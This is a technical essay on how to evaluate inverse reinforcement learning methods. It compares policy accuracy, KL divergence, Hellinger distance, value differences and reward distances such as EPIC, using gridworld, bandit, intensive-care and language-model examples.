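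Many researchers who train robots to imitate people have defended reverse KL. Their usual example is an expert with two good ways of doing something, such as swerving left or right around an obstacle. A policy that can only represent a single bell curve over steering angles can't do both. Minimising forward KL spreads the curve over both swerves and centres it on the obstacle, while minimising reverse KL centres it on one of the swerves. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) reports this pattern in small simulated tasks, where policies trained with reverse KL reproduced one of the demonstrated behaviours and those trained with forward KL interpolated unsafely between them. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) adopts reverse KL for the same reason. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) adds that reverse KL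 evaluates the learner in the states that the learner itself visits.

The swerving example is about training a policy that is too simple for its task, so it is weaker as an argument about scoring. When there are only a few separate actions, a soft planner can give left and right 50% each, and there is no action in between to average to. A recovered policy that only ever swerves left misrepresents the expert's preferences, and forward KL penalises this heavily.

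The shortfall identity gives a better argument for reverse KL. If the expert is soft-optimal for the true reward, applying the identity with the policies swapped shows that τ times the reverse trajectory KL is how much less the recovered policy earns than the expert under the true reward, counting the entropy bonus. Forward KL measures what the expert would lose under the recovered reward, which matters less to someone who plans to run the recovered policy.

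Forward KL can also be too small when the recovered policy takes dangerous actions that the expert almost never takes. If the expert drives off a cliff once in a million visits to a state and the recovered policy does so once in a hundred, the forward KL is 0.010 nats and the reverse KL is 0.082. Even the reverse KL is smaller than the penalty for many harmless errors. An evaluator concerned about rare disasters needs a measure that accounts for how harmful they are.

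In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) ran an early comparison of fitting methods on both forward and reverse KL. They derived a way to adjust a reward to reduce a chosen divergence between the states the expert visits and those the learner visits, and built three variants, which minimise forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a bounded, symmetric relative of KL). In one test, a simulated robot arm's fingertip had to spread its time around one or two goals in a specified pattern. The forward-KL variant beat the competing methods on forward KL, as expected, but on reverse KL the Jensen–Shannon variant beat them and the reverse-KL variant did not. So one can't safely infer from a method's training objective which measure it will do best on.

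They then gave each variant a single expert trajectory on four simulated walking and running tasks. On three of the tasks, all variants earned between 89% and 95% of the expert's true reward, and differed by at most two percentage points within each task. On the fourth, which simulates a four-legged "ant", the forward-KL variant earned 82%, the Jensen–Shannon variant 77% and the reverse-KL variant 63%. With four trajectories the gap nearly vanished (83%, 81% and 82%). Each figure averages only three runs. The experiment compared distributions of states, so it is only indirect evidence about KL between action probabilities.

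Researchers don't always agree on which direction of KL divergence a method minimises. Sun and van der Schaar list AIRL as minimising reverse KL, whereas Ni and colleagues argue that it approximates forward KL over trajectories, with biased weights. An evaluator should therefore state the direction as a formula.

### Infinite scores

If the expert sometimes takes an action to which the recovered policy gives zero probability, the KL in that state is infinite. One such state with positive weight makes the average infinite, however good the policy is elsewhere. This always happens when the expert is stochastic and the recovered policy is greedy. For example, if a walker goes right 27% of the time and the recovered policy always goes up, the KL is infinite even though the policy accuracy is 100%.

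When the expert is deterministic and takes action a\* in state s, the formula reduces to −ln π̂(a\*|s). The score is then 0.22 if the recovered policy gives the expert's action a probability of 80%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. If both policies are deterministic, each state scores either zero or infinity, so a policy with one mismatch scores the same as a policy with a thousand.

The simplest way to keep the KL divergence finite is to use a soft-optimal policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that such a policy gives every action a positive probability when the reward is bounded. A computer may still round a tiny probability down to zero, so the evaluator can work with log-probabilities throughout, using ln π̂ = Q/τ − ln Σ exp(Q/τ).

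Soft planning doesn't prevent scores that are finite but enormous, like that of Kim and colleagues' AIRL model on the pedestrians' actions.

Another remedy is smoothing, which mixes the recovered policy with a small amount of random choice:

π̂′(a|s) = (1 − ε) π̂(a|s) + ε/|A|

With smoothing, the KL divergence at any state is at most ln(|A|/ε). But the choice of ε can determine the result. For the walker and the policy that always goes up, the smoothed KL is 0.85 nats at ε = 0.01, 1.46 at ε = 0.001 and 3.32 at ε = 0.000001. Each tenfold reduction in ε adds about 0.62 nats.

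The choice of ε can change which method ranks higher. In an example with ten states, the expert goes up 73% of the time in every state. Method A recovers the probabilities exactly in nine states and always goes up in the tenth. Method B picks at random everywhere, for an average KL of 0.111. Method A's average KL is 0.085 at ε = 0.01, which is better than Method B's, but 0.146 at ε = 0.001, which is worse. An evaluator who smooths should therefore apply the same ε to every method, report it, and check whether the ranking holds at other values.

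The squared Hellinger distance avoids the problem without a parameter to choose:

H²(s) = Σₐ (√π(a|s) − √π̂(a|s))²

The squared Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 2, treats the two policies symmetrically and never exceeds the KL divergence. For the walker at the start square, it is 0.020 for the recovered policy with the mud penalty of 0.4 and 0.29 for the policy that always goes up. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also cite a result that the squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions limits how much reward an imitator can lose, even when the reward is not known in advance.

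Because Hellinger distance is bounded, it barely separates bad policies from terrible ones. With a deterministic expert, a recovered policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 1% scores 1.80, and one that gives it 0.01% scores 1.98, while the corresponding KL divergences are 4.6 and 9.2. Hellinger distance also isn't directly linked to likelihood, so an evaluator can't estimate it simply by averaging the log-probabilities of recorded actions. When the recovered policy is stochastic and the expert's probabilities are available, it makes sense to report KL as the main score and Hellinger distance as a check that a few extreme states aren't responsible for the ranking.

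### A test on learned choices

*Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) uses KL from true to recovered probabilities as its main measure of how well a method recovers values. In a bandit task, a person or animal repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, that give rewards with different probabilities. The paper models the subject as keeping a value for each arm and updating it after every reward. A learning rate sets how quickly the value changes, and a sensitivity sets how strongly rewards affect it. The subject then chooses by a softmax over the values. Fitting this model means inferring the values from the choices, which the paper describes as a special case of IRL with a trivial state space.

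They simulated 1,000 subjects for each version of the task, with 200 choices per subject. Because they generated the data, they knew the true choice probabilities at every step and could average the KL over steps. They call this an indirect metric because researchers usually want the values, but the KL compares only the probabilities that the values produce. The table gives the median for two of their six set-ups. In the two-arm version, all arms share one learning rate and one sensitivity, while in the ten-arm version each arm has its own.

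| Fitting method | Two arms | Ten arms |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian sampling | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Direct search from five starting points | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| Convex approximation | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| Convex approximation, then parameter fitting | 0.004 | 0.034 |

Zhu and colleagues introduced the convex approximation, and its main advantage is speed. Every method is close to the true policy with two arms, but with ten, the approximation alone has nine times the KL of Bayesian sampling. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.010 at a given step means that no choice probability is off by more than 0.07, while 0.09 allows an error of up to 0.21. Zhu and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy minor because real experiments are rarely that complicated.

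The ten-arm results also show that methods with the same KL score can differ in how accurately they recover the parameters. Direct search and the approximation with parameter fitting both have a median KL of 0.034, but the typical error in the ten recovered sensitivities, measured as the length of the error vector, is 5.9 for direct search and 8.2 for the other method. Zhu and colleagues suggest that several sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. If so, the equal KL scores are correct because the two fits describe the subject's choices equally well, but a researcher who wants to interpret the sensitivities needs to check them separately.

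## The case for judging value or reward instead

Someone who plans to run a recovered policy usually wants to know how much reward it will lose. The value difference gives this in the units of the task:

value difference at s = V(s; π) − V(s; π̂)

V(s; π) is the total true reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The values of both the expert's policy and π̂ use the true reward, even though the planner found π̂ with the recovered reward. Arora and Doshi combine the differences in value across all states into one number, the inverse learning error, and prefer it to a comparison of policies. The error is zero whenever the two policies have the same value in every state, so choosing a different but equally good route does not increase it.

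The table gives the true reward lost from the start square of the walk. The first column compares greedy policies, and the second compares soft policies with τ = 1 and ordinary Q-values.

| Recovered reward | Greedy planner | Soft planner |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped | 0 | 0 |
| Mud penalty of 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Cheap mud | 1 | 0.33 |
| All zero | 0 or unlimited | 2.42 |

With the soft planner, the value difference ranks these rewards in the same order as KL divergence. With the greedy planner, the value difference for the all-zero reward depends on the tie-breaking. It is zero if the walker goes home and unlimited if the walker paces back and forth forever.

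Value is most useful when some mistakes reduce reward far more than others. In the 2012 sailing task, for instance, two algorithms matched the expert equally often, but only one lost reward.

The comparison can mislead when the expert's policy is random. The soft walker averages −2.58 from the start because it sometimes takes the mud or turns back, while a walker who follows the best route earns −2. A greedy policy planned with a slightly wrong reward would beat the expert by 0.58, and the inverse learning error would count that as a mistake. Planning both policies in the same way avoids the problem.

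The value difference also requires the true reward, so it is mainly useful for testing methods during development, as Arora and Doshi note. It applies only to the environment in which the evaluator computes it.

### Distances between rewards

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) objects to any test that plans with the learned reward and then examines the resulting behaviour. A correct reward can fail such a test because the planner did badly, and a wrong one can pass because its errors don't affect behaviour in the test environment. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the algorithm learns that C is better than B. The agent still goes to A, so the test misses the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite.

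Their alternative, called EPIC, compares the two rewards without planning. It first removes shaping by replacing each reward with a standard version:

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from distributions the evaluator chooses. If shaping raises the reward for entering s′, it lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by the same amount, and the formula cancels the two. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. It is a pseudometric, so it can be zero for two rewards whose numbers differ, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025)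 explains.

In the example, suppose entering A, B and C is worth 2, 1 and 0 to the user, but 2, 0 and 1 under the learned reward. If the evaluator weights all transitions equally, the correlation and the EPIC distance are both 0.5. Policy accuracy is still 100% for an agent choosing among the three. If the expert is soft-optimal, it chooses B more often than C, so KL divergence detects the error (0.155 nats at τ = 1). The example is therefore a better argument against policy accuracy than against KL.

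Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the true reward lost, even under dynamics that the evaluator has never seen:

reward lost ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. For every transition, K times the evaluator's probability must be at least the probability that the optimal policies make that transition at any given step. At γ = 0.99, the bound is at least 1,600 ‖R‖₂ times the distance if K is 1 or more. So the loss goes to zero as the distance does, but the bound is too loose to predict the loss in practice. A large distance may also be harmless. For instance, if the next state doesn't depend on the action, every policy earns the same, however wrong the reward is.

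EPIC also has weaknesses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that its standardisation step evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike those in its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. Two reward functions can share a large component that has no effect in the actual environment, such as rewards for impossible transitions. This makes them correlate almost perfectly even if they rank the possible policies in opposite orders. STARC's own distances use the environment's dynamics to remove such components.

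Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, note that researchers have no agreed measure of the distance between an estimated set of rewards and the true set. Their distance compares the values of one policy under the two rewards, averaged over the states it visits. If that distance is small for a near-optimal policy, and the learned reward never exceeds the true one, planning with the learned reward gives a policy that is close to optimal under the true reward. But shaping can change the distance. The shaped reward from the walk gives the gravel square a value of −6 instead of −1, so it counts as far from the true reward even though it produces the same behaviour.

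### A reward that only copies the expert

The strongest argument against comparing policies uses the log-probability reward, r(s,a) = τ ln π(a|s). It reproduces the expert's soft policy, so KL divergence is zero and policy accuracy is 100%, but it contains nothing about the expert's goals. If V = 0 in every next state, Q(s,a) is simply r(s,a), and the soft Bellman equation gives

V(s) = τ ln Σₐ exp(r(s,a)/τ) = τ ln Σₐ π(a|s) = τ ln 1 = 0

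So V = 0 solves the equation. The transition dynamics appear in it only through the expected value of the next state, which is zero everywhere, so the proof holds for any dynamics. If a road closes or a floor becomes slippery, the planner still returns the old policy, because the agent receives reward for doing what the expert used to do.

The table covers two changes to the walk. In the first, the gravel and the mud swap places. In the second, a wall stands between the gravel and home, and a walker who tries to step through it stays on the gravel and still loses 1 for the step. For each change, the table compares the policy from the log-probability reward with the policy a soft walker would adopt under the true reward. Both policies use the soft Bellman equation with τ = 1.

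| Environment | Policy accuracy | Average KL | True reward lost from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Gravel and mud swapped | 67% | 0.154 | 0.57 |
| Wall between gravel and home | 33% | 0.375 | 21 |

With the wall in place, a walker with the true reward usually goes through the mud and earns about −4. The copied policy earns about −25 because it keeps climbing to the gravel and walking into the wall. KL reveals both failures once the evaluator computes it in the changed environment, but it understates how much worse the failure with the wall is. The average KL is 2.4 times as large with the wall as after the swap, while the loss of reward is 37 times as large.

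In the original environment the value difference is also zero, because the two policies are identical. The argument therefore counts against any test run in only one environment, including a test of value. EPIC detects the error because it compares the rewards on combinations of action and next square that don't occur in the original walk. The true reward depends on which square the walker enters, but the log-probability reward depends only on the direction chosen.

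Practical methods can learn this kind of reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and showed that its simplest version, when trained to perfection, learns ln π. They call this reward "heavily entangled" with the training environment. In their experiments, after the environment changed, the reward only encouraged the agent to mimic the expert.

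Their remedy is to let the learned reward depend only on the current state. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment meets a technical condition (which holds, for example, if the agent can always stay put), then a reward that reproduces the expert's policy in one environment gives the right policy under any dynamics. They also prove that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Policy comparison is therefore much more informative in this setting, but only to someone who already knows that the expert's reward depends only on the state.

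### Evidence from intensive care

*Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how a policy can match an expert's actions even when its reward is implausible. The study used records of 9,404 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. In each two-hour window, clinicians chose one of four levels of intravenous fluid and one of four levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The method predicted the patient's next condition under each treatment and used a variant of AIRL to infer how much the clinicians valued that condition.

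Chang and colleagues compared a linear reward, which can only rise or fall steadily with each measurement, with an additive one, which adds up a separate curve for each measurement. The resulting policies matched the clinicians' actions 74.8% and 74.7% of the time, respectively. But the linear reward rose with lactate, although the clinicians' guidelines treat high lactate as a warning sign, and it was also higher with lower systolic blood pressure and deeper coma. Its policy prescribed only fluids, while the clinicians also used vasopressors. The policy could reach this accuracy only if clinicians withheld vasopressors in most windows, so part of its score probably reflects how often they did so.

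The additive reward was more plausible but had odd features. For example, it gave a high reward to a systolic pressure of around 200, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the type of model. The resulting policy used both treatments, but more often and at higher doses than the clinicians did. The clinicians' actual reward is unknown, so these judgements are based on medical guidelines and on a reward that other clinicians designed.

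Early in training, the method also pushed the policy towards one that copied the clinicians directly. Without this behaviour-cloning term, the additive model's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 12.9%, compared with about 6% for a random choice among the 16 dose combinations. Chang and colleagues warn that a policy can get good accuracy from such a term alone, which could also happen with Hybrid-AIRL. The study doesn't report KL divergence, which might well have shown the linear model's neglect of vasopressors, so its evidence is against policy accuracy in particular.

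Chang and colleagues also simulated sepsis treatment with 1,440 states and a known reward, which allows a test of value difference. When the true reward was a curved function of the patient's measurements and the discount factor was 0.9, their linear model earned −6.449 against the expert's −0.883, so the bad fit was visible in the value difference. When the true reward was linear and the discount factor was 0.5, the linear model earned 0.343 against the expert's 0.345, a gap within the margin of error. Its reward for glucose nevertheless had the wrong sign, which was visible from comparing the rewards directly but not from the value difference.

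### A small change in KL and a large change in reward

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which KL and true reward seem to support different conclusions about how well the expert's behaviour was recovered. The expert is a language model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to score well on a reward model fitted to people's preferences. Beigi and colleagues chose the reward model for this training, so they can treat its scores as the true reward. Their method infers a reward by learning to pick the expert's response out of a set whose other responses come from the model before this training. It then trains a new policy on the inferred reward.

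The baselines for this policy are imitation learning, which trains directly on the expert's responses, and DPO, which treats the expert's responses as preferred to the original model's. The KL is reverse KL, with the learned policy as the first argument. The win rate is how often GPT-4 rated the policy's response above the expert's.

| Policy | Reverse KL | True reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
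| Original model | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation learning | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| IR³'s inferred reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Expert | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Imitation learning closes 68% of the gap in true reward between the original model and the expert, but reduces reverse KL by only 3.5%. Someone who saw only the KL figure would conclude that imitation had barely helped.

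One possible explanation is the unit of measurement. If 0.0458 were the KL between complete responses in nats, Pinsker's inequality would limit the difference in any probability to 0.15. With an impartial judge, the original model would then win at least 35% of comparisons with the expert on the same prompts, but it won 18.2%. The KL figures are more likely averages per token, although Beigi and colleagues don't describe how they estimated them. Such an average may change very little when the policy changes only a few decisive tokens, such as those that begin a refusal.

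The direction of KL may also matter. The imitation learner was trained on forward KL, which could have fallen a lot while reverse KL hardly changed. The comparison doesn't report the learner's forward KL. For IR³, the appendix gives forward KL under the standard settings as 0.021 in some tables and 0.21 in another.

The KL difference of 0.0016 could also be noise. The comparison has no error bars, and the intervals reported for KL in a related experiment are about as large as the estimates, such as 0.025 ± 0.03. If those intervals aren't misprints, the difference is far too small to interpret. The "true reward" is also a reward model, which can give high scores for superficial features such as length. But GPT-4 also preferred the imitation learner to the original model, so the improvement in reward is probably not entirely an artefact of the scoring.

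The two measures still rank all five policies in the same order. In the related experiment, Beigi and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with five different reward models, and KL divergence, lost reward and the correlation between the inferred and true rewards all ranked the five in the same order. These results are a good reason not to infer the size of a loss from the size of a KL divergence, but little reason to think that choosing by KL divergence led to the wrong policy.

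### What action probabilities reveal about value

Defenders of KL can reply that, when the environment stays fixed, every reward that fits a soft-optimal expert gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves. These rewards differ only by shaping, which changes every policy's value from a given state by the same amount and so cancels in the difference.

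Even the log-probability reward therefore gives the right comparison. In the original walk, going up and then home earns −0.31 − 0.20 = −0.52 under this reward, and going right and then home earns −1.31 − 0.20 = −1.52. The difference is 1, the same as under the true reward, where the totals are −2 and −3.

An evaluator who has the expert's action probabilities can thus compute value differences without knowing the true reward, which removes the main practical objection to using value differences. If the temperature is unknown, the results are still correct up to a scale factor, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Knowing only the expert's most probable actions would not be enough, because the evaluator could tell that going up is better than going right but not by how much.

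The reply depends on the expert being soft-optimal. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so the choices alone can't show that the assumption is false. The logarithm also makes rare actions hard to handle. In the paper's bound on reward error, one term is proportional to 1/√p, where p is a lower limit on the action probabilities. That factor is 10 when p is 0.01 and 100 when p is 0.0001.

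If the dynamics or the discount factor may change, the evaluator needs information beyond the expert's choices. One option is to specify the reward of one action in every state. In the walk, given the temperature and a reward of −1 for an ordinary step, the algorithm can work out all six rewards, including the mud penalty. Another option is to add data on outcomes, which the paper tests in a simulation with 20 actions. A second dataset records the states and the rewards received but not the actions. With 5,000 extra trajectories, the mean squared error of the recovered reward was 0.210, compared with 0.443 for the same method using only an action with a known reward. With 100 extra trajectories, there was no clear improvement.

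### Computing KL after conditions change

KL divergence can also be part of a test under new conditions. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses it this way in a related problem, where several agents repeatedly choose actions and a hidden rule turns their joint choice into payoffs. Each agent keeps a score for every action, updates the scores from the payoffs, and chooses by a softmax with some extra random exploration. DIML infers the payoff rule from the record of actions.

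An and Du measure the error in the recovered payoff differences directly. They also change the agents' learning rate, temperature and exploration rate, simulate the new agents under the true rule and under the inferred rule, and compute the KL divergence from the first distribution of joint actions to the second. A method that could only reproduce the old agents' behaviour would do badly on this test.

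With four agents and five actions each, DIML had the lowest error on both measures. A version that assumed the wrong learning parameters did much worse, especially on KL after the change. A high KL after the change can therefore mean that either the payoffs or the model of the agents is wrong, and comparing the payoffs directly helps to tell which. In games with 40 to 300 agents, the payoff error stayed very small while the KL rose with the number of agents. An and Du attribute the rise to the growing complexity of the joint behaviour.

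Their test changes the agents and leaves the payoff rule unchanged. For a single expert, the corresponding test would change the transition dynamics, plan again with both the true and the recovered reward, and compare the resulting policies, as in the table for the swapped squares and the wall. This test requires either the true reward or new demonstrations from the expert in the changed environment. It also covers only the changes the evaluator tries. Testing the swap alone would not have revealed a loss as large as the one behind the wall.

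## When policy accuracy and KL divergence disagree

Suppose an expert chooses between two actions in three equally weighted states. It takes the first action 90% of the time in one state, 60% in another and 51% in the last. One method recovers policy A, which takes the first action 99.9% of the time in every state. Another method recovers policy B, which matches the expert's probabilities in the first two states but takes the first action 49% of the time in the last.

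| State | Expert | Policy A | KL of A | Policy B | KL of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.367 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.999, 0.001 | 2.091 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0 |
| 51/49 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.999, 0.001 | 2.692 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.0008 |
| Mean KL | | | 1.72 | | 0.0003 |
| Policy accuracy | | 100% | | 67% | |

A is more accurate than B, but its KL divergence is about 6,400 times B's and 13 times the 0.13 of a policy that tosses a coin in every state.

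If the expert is soft-optimal, the probabilities also show how much each choice matters. The formula for the soft-optimal policy that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use gives

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = τ ln[π(a|s)/π(b|s)]

With τ = 1, the first action's Q-value is higher than the second's by 2.20 in the 90/10 state, 0.41 in the 60/40 state and 0.04 in the 51/49 state. If B always takes its preferred action, its one mismatch therefore lowers the Q-value by 0.04. A's probabilities imply a difference of 6.91 in every state, which is about 170 times the expert's actual difference in the 51/49 state. A is slightly better for predicting the expert's favourite action, but B is better for estimating how strongly the expert prefers it.

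### The KL cost of changing the top action

A low KL divergence does limit how badly a policy can do on accuracy. Let Δ be the difference between the expert's two highest probabilities in a state. By Pinsker's inequality, no probability in the recovered policy can be off by more than √(KL/2). For another action to overtake the expert's favourite, the favourite must lose probability and the other action must gain it, and the two errors must add up to at least Δ. So

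Δ ≤ 2√(KL/2), which gives KL ≥ Δ²/2

The same result follows from the form of Pinsker's inequality in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), in which KL is at least half the square of the summed errors. A weaker version, from a proof in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), allows a single probability to be off by √(2 KL), twice as much as the first version allows, and would give only Δ²/8.

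We can also find the exact minimum. The cheapest way to change the top action is to move probability from the expert's favourite, with probability p₁, to its second choice, with probability p₂, until the two are equal. Both then have probability (p₁ + p₂)/2, and the other actions keep theirs. The KL divergence at that point is

p₁ ln[2p₁/(p₁ + p₂)] + p₂ ln[2p₂/(p₁ + p₂)]

Promoting a less likely action would cost more, because the gap to close is wider.

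| Expert's top two probabilities | Δ | Δ²/2 | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0201 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.368 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The last row shows the deterministic expert, for whom the minimum KL is ln 2. In the 51/49 state, B's KL is 0.0008, four times the minimum, because B reverses the expert's probabilities to 49/51, while the minimum is at a 50/50 tie.

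Pinsker's inequality gives a nearly exact bound when the expert chooses between two actions with similar probabilities, but the bound is too low when the expert spreads its choices over many actions. If the top two actions have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04, Δ²/2 is again 0.0002, while the exact minimum is 0.002. Dividing Δ²/2 by p₁ + p₂ removes most of the error and still gives a valid lower bound.

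Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn a similar argument into a limit on lost reward. They consider a single state with m actions and an observer who takes the best action under the recovered reward. If δ = √(KL/2) and mδ is below 1, the true reward lost is at most

τ ln[(1 + mδ)/(1 − mδ)]

For B in the 51/49 state this gives 0.08, twice the actual loss. The proof uses reverse KL but needs only the limit on each probability's error, so it holds for either direction of KL. At a KL of 0.01, the limit is 0.28τ with two actions and 0.74τ with five. With eight actions, there is no limit once KL reaches 0.03.

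### From one state to an average

Published KL figures are usually averages over states, and an average can hide a few large errors. Suppose the mean KL is ε, and consider the states where the expert's gap is at least Δ and the recovered policy has a different top action. Each contributes at least Δ²/2 to the average, multiplied by its weight, and no state contributes less than zero. Their total weight therefore satisfies

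weight of clear disagreements ≤ 2ε/Δ²

With ε = 0.01 and Δ = 0.8, the limit is about 3%. The next table gives the limit for other values, using the exact minimum of ln 2 for the deterministic expert.

| Mean KL | Gap of at least 0.2 | Gap of at least 0.5 | Gap of at least 0.8 | Deterministic expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.14% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 8% | 3% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | no limit | 80% | 31% | 14% |

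The mean KL alone shows where policy B's mismatch must be. With Δ = 0.2, the limit is 1.3%, well below each state's weight of 33%, so B must agree with the expert in the 90/10 and 60/40 states. With Δ = 0.02, the limit is 133%, which rules out nothing because it exceeds 100%.

In the bandit simulations of Zhu and colleagues, the guarantee weakens quickly as KL rises. For the median simulated subject in the ten-arm version, Bayesian sampling (KL 0.010) can get the most probable arm wrong in at most 8% of the steps where the subject's top two probabilities differ by at least 0.5. For the convex approximation (KL 0.09), the limit is 72%. The true rate may be far lower, since the bound assumes that all of the divergence comes from changes to the top action and that each change adds as little divergence as possible.

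To convert a KL score into a minimum accuracy, an evaluator also needs to know how many states have small gaps. For any threshold Δ, a mean KL of ε guarantees an accuracy of at least 1 − 2ε/Δ² minus the total weight of the states whose gap is below Δ. If every gap is at least 0.8, a mean KL of 0.01 guarantees an accuracy of about 97%. If the expert is nearly indifferent in half the states, a learned policy with the same KL could have an accuracy of 50%.

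The bound depends on differences in probability, which barely grow once a preference is strong. If the expert's best action is better by 5τ and the recovered policy favours another, the KL divergence in that state is at least 0.65 nats. If it is better by 100,000τ, the minimum is only 0.69. This matters in tasks like the sailing simulator in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the true reward weight is −100,000 for heading into the wind and between −1 and −4 for other directions. Wrongly favouring the heading into the wind in one state out of 10,000 could add as little as 0.00007 nats to the mean KL. A low mean therefore rules out many clear disagreements, but the recovered policy could still make a disastrous choice in one state.

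### No guarantee in the other direction

A policy can have perfect accuracy and an arbitrarily large KL divergence. Policy A's most probable action matches the expert's in all three states, however little probability the policy gives to the second action. Its mean KL is 1.72 when that probability is 0.001 and 4.00 when it is one in a million, and each further tenfold reduction adds 0.76.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the two measures can still disagree however much data the observer has. They study an observer watching a "no-regret" agent, which is still learning which actions give the most reward and whose average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero. When there is only one state, the observer can keep its total loss within 1 of the agent's by guessing that the agent's latest action is worth 1 and the others 0. But for any rule the observer uses, there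 is some no-regret agent for which the total KL divergence between the soft policies of the guessed and true rewards grows in proportion to time.

Their proof uses an agent that always takes the same action. This agent has no regret whether that action is worth 1 and the others 0, or all actions are worth the same. With two actions and τ = 1, the soft policy takes that action 73% of the time under the first reward and 50% under the second. The observer's best compromise is 62%, which leaves a reverse KL of 0.029 nats per step whichever reward is true. After 1,000 steps the total is 29 nats, and the observer still can't tell the two rewards apart.

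This objection to KL is weaker than it may seem. The agent in the proof never acts according to either soft policy, so the test requires the observer to predict probabilities that it can't infer from the agent's behaviour. For an agent that settles into soft-optimal behaviour, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can estimate the rewards, up to a constant, from action frequencies, with an average error that shrinks to zero. They conjecture that a similar guarantee holds for KL.

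### Near ties

When accuracy and KL are both low, the mismatches are mostly in states where the expert has almost no preference between actions. Policy B is the extreme case. The recovered reward is then close to the true one, at least in its effects on behaviour, so it would be wrong to reject the method for its low accuracy. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) notes that gridworld states often have several optimal actions, and that these exact ties also make high accuracy hard to reach.

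Two actions can be nearly tied in probability but not in reward. If the expert's temperature were 100 instead of 1, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would imply a Q-value difference of 4 instead of 0.04. Whether that difference is small depends on the task, so an evaluator who knows the true Q-values should report the loss in Q-value at each mismatch as well as the gap in probability.

Small losses can also add up. For two nearly equal actions, the minimum KL of a mismatch is about (Q-value difference/τ)²/8, so halving the difference halves the loss but quarters the KL. One hundred mistakes that each lose 0.04 lose as much in total as one mistake that loses 4. With τ = 1, the minimum total KL is only 0.02 for the 100 small mistakes, compared with 0.60 for the large one. Near ties are therefore harmless individually, but may not be when a long task contains hundreds of them and the recovered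 policy gets most of them wrong.

Policy accuracy can rank a worse model above a perfect one when the evaluator knows only one action the expert took in each state. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026), which examines how to score language models that simulate people's responses, gives counterexamples in which the person's one recorded action isn't the most probable one and the worse model puts all its probability on the recorded action. In the three-state example, one draw from each state has only a 28% chance of matching the expert's favourite action all three times. The rest of the time, a policy that happened to copy the three draws would outscore the expert's own policy. This reversal comes from sampling and fades as more actions are recorded in each state, because over many draws no policy can beat one that shares the expert's favourite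 action in every state. A simulated study avoids the problem because it computes policy accuracy from the expert's full policy.

### Overconfidence

Policy A has the opposite combination, with high accuracy and high KL divergence. It ranks the actions correctly but greatly exaggerates the differences between them. The ranking is usable in the environment where the method learned it, but the Q-values don't show which trade-offs the expert would accept, because they imply that the expert's preferences are equally strong in all three states.

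An evaluator can check for overconfidence by multiplying all the recovered Q-values by a single factor and recomputing KL. The factor that minimises KL lowers A's mean from 1.72 to 0.07. Most of the divergence therefore came from the overall scale of the Q-values, and the rest comes from A treating a strong preference and a near tie alike.

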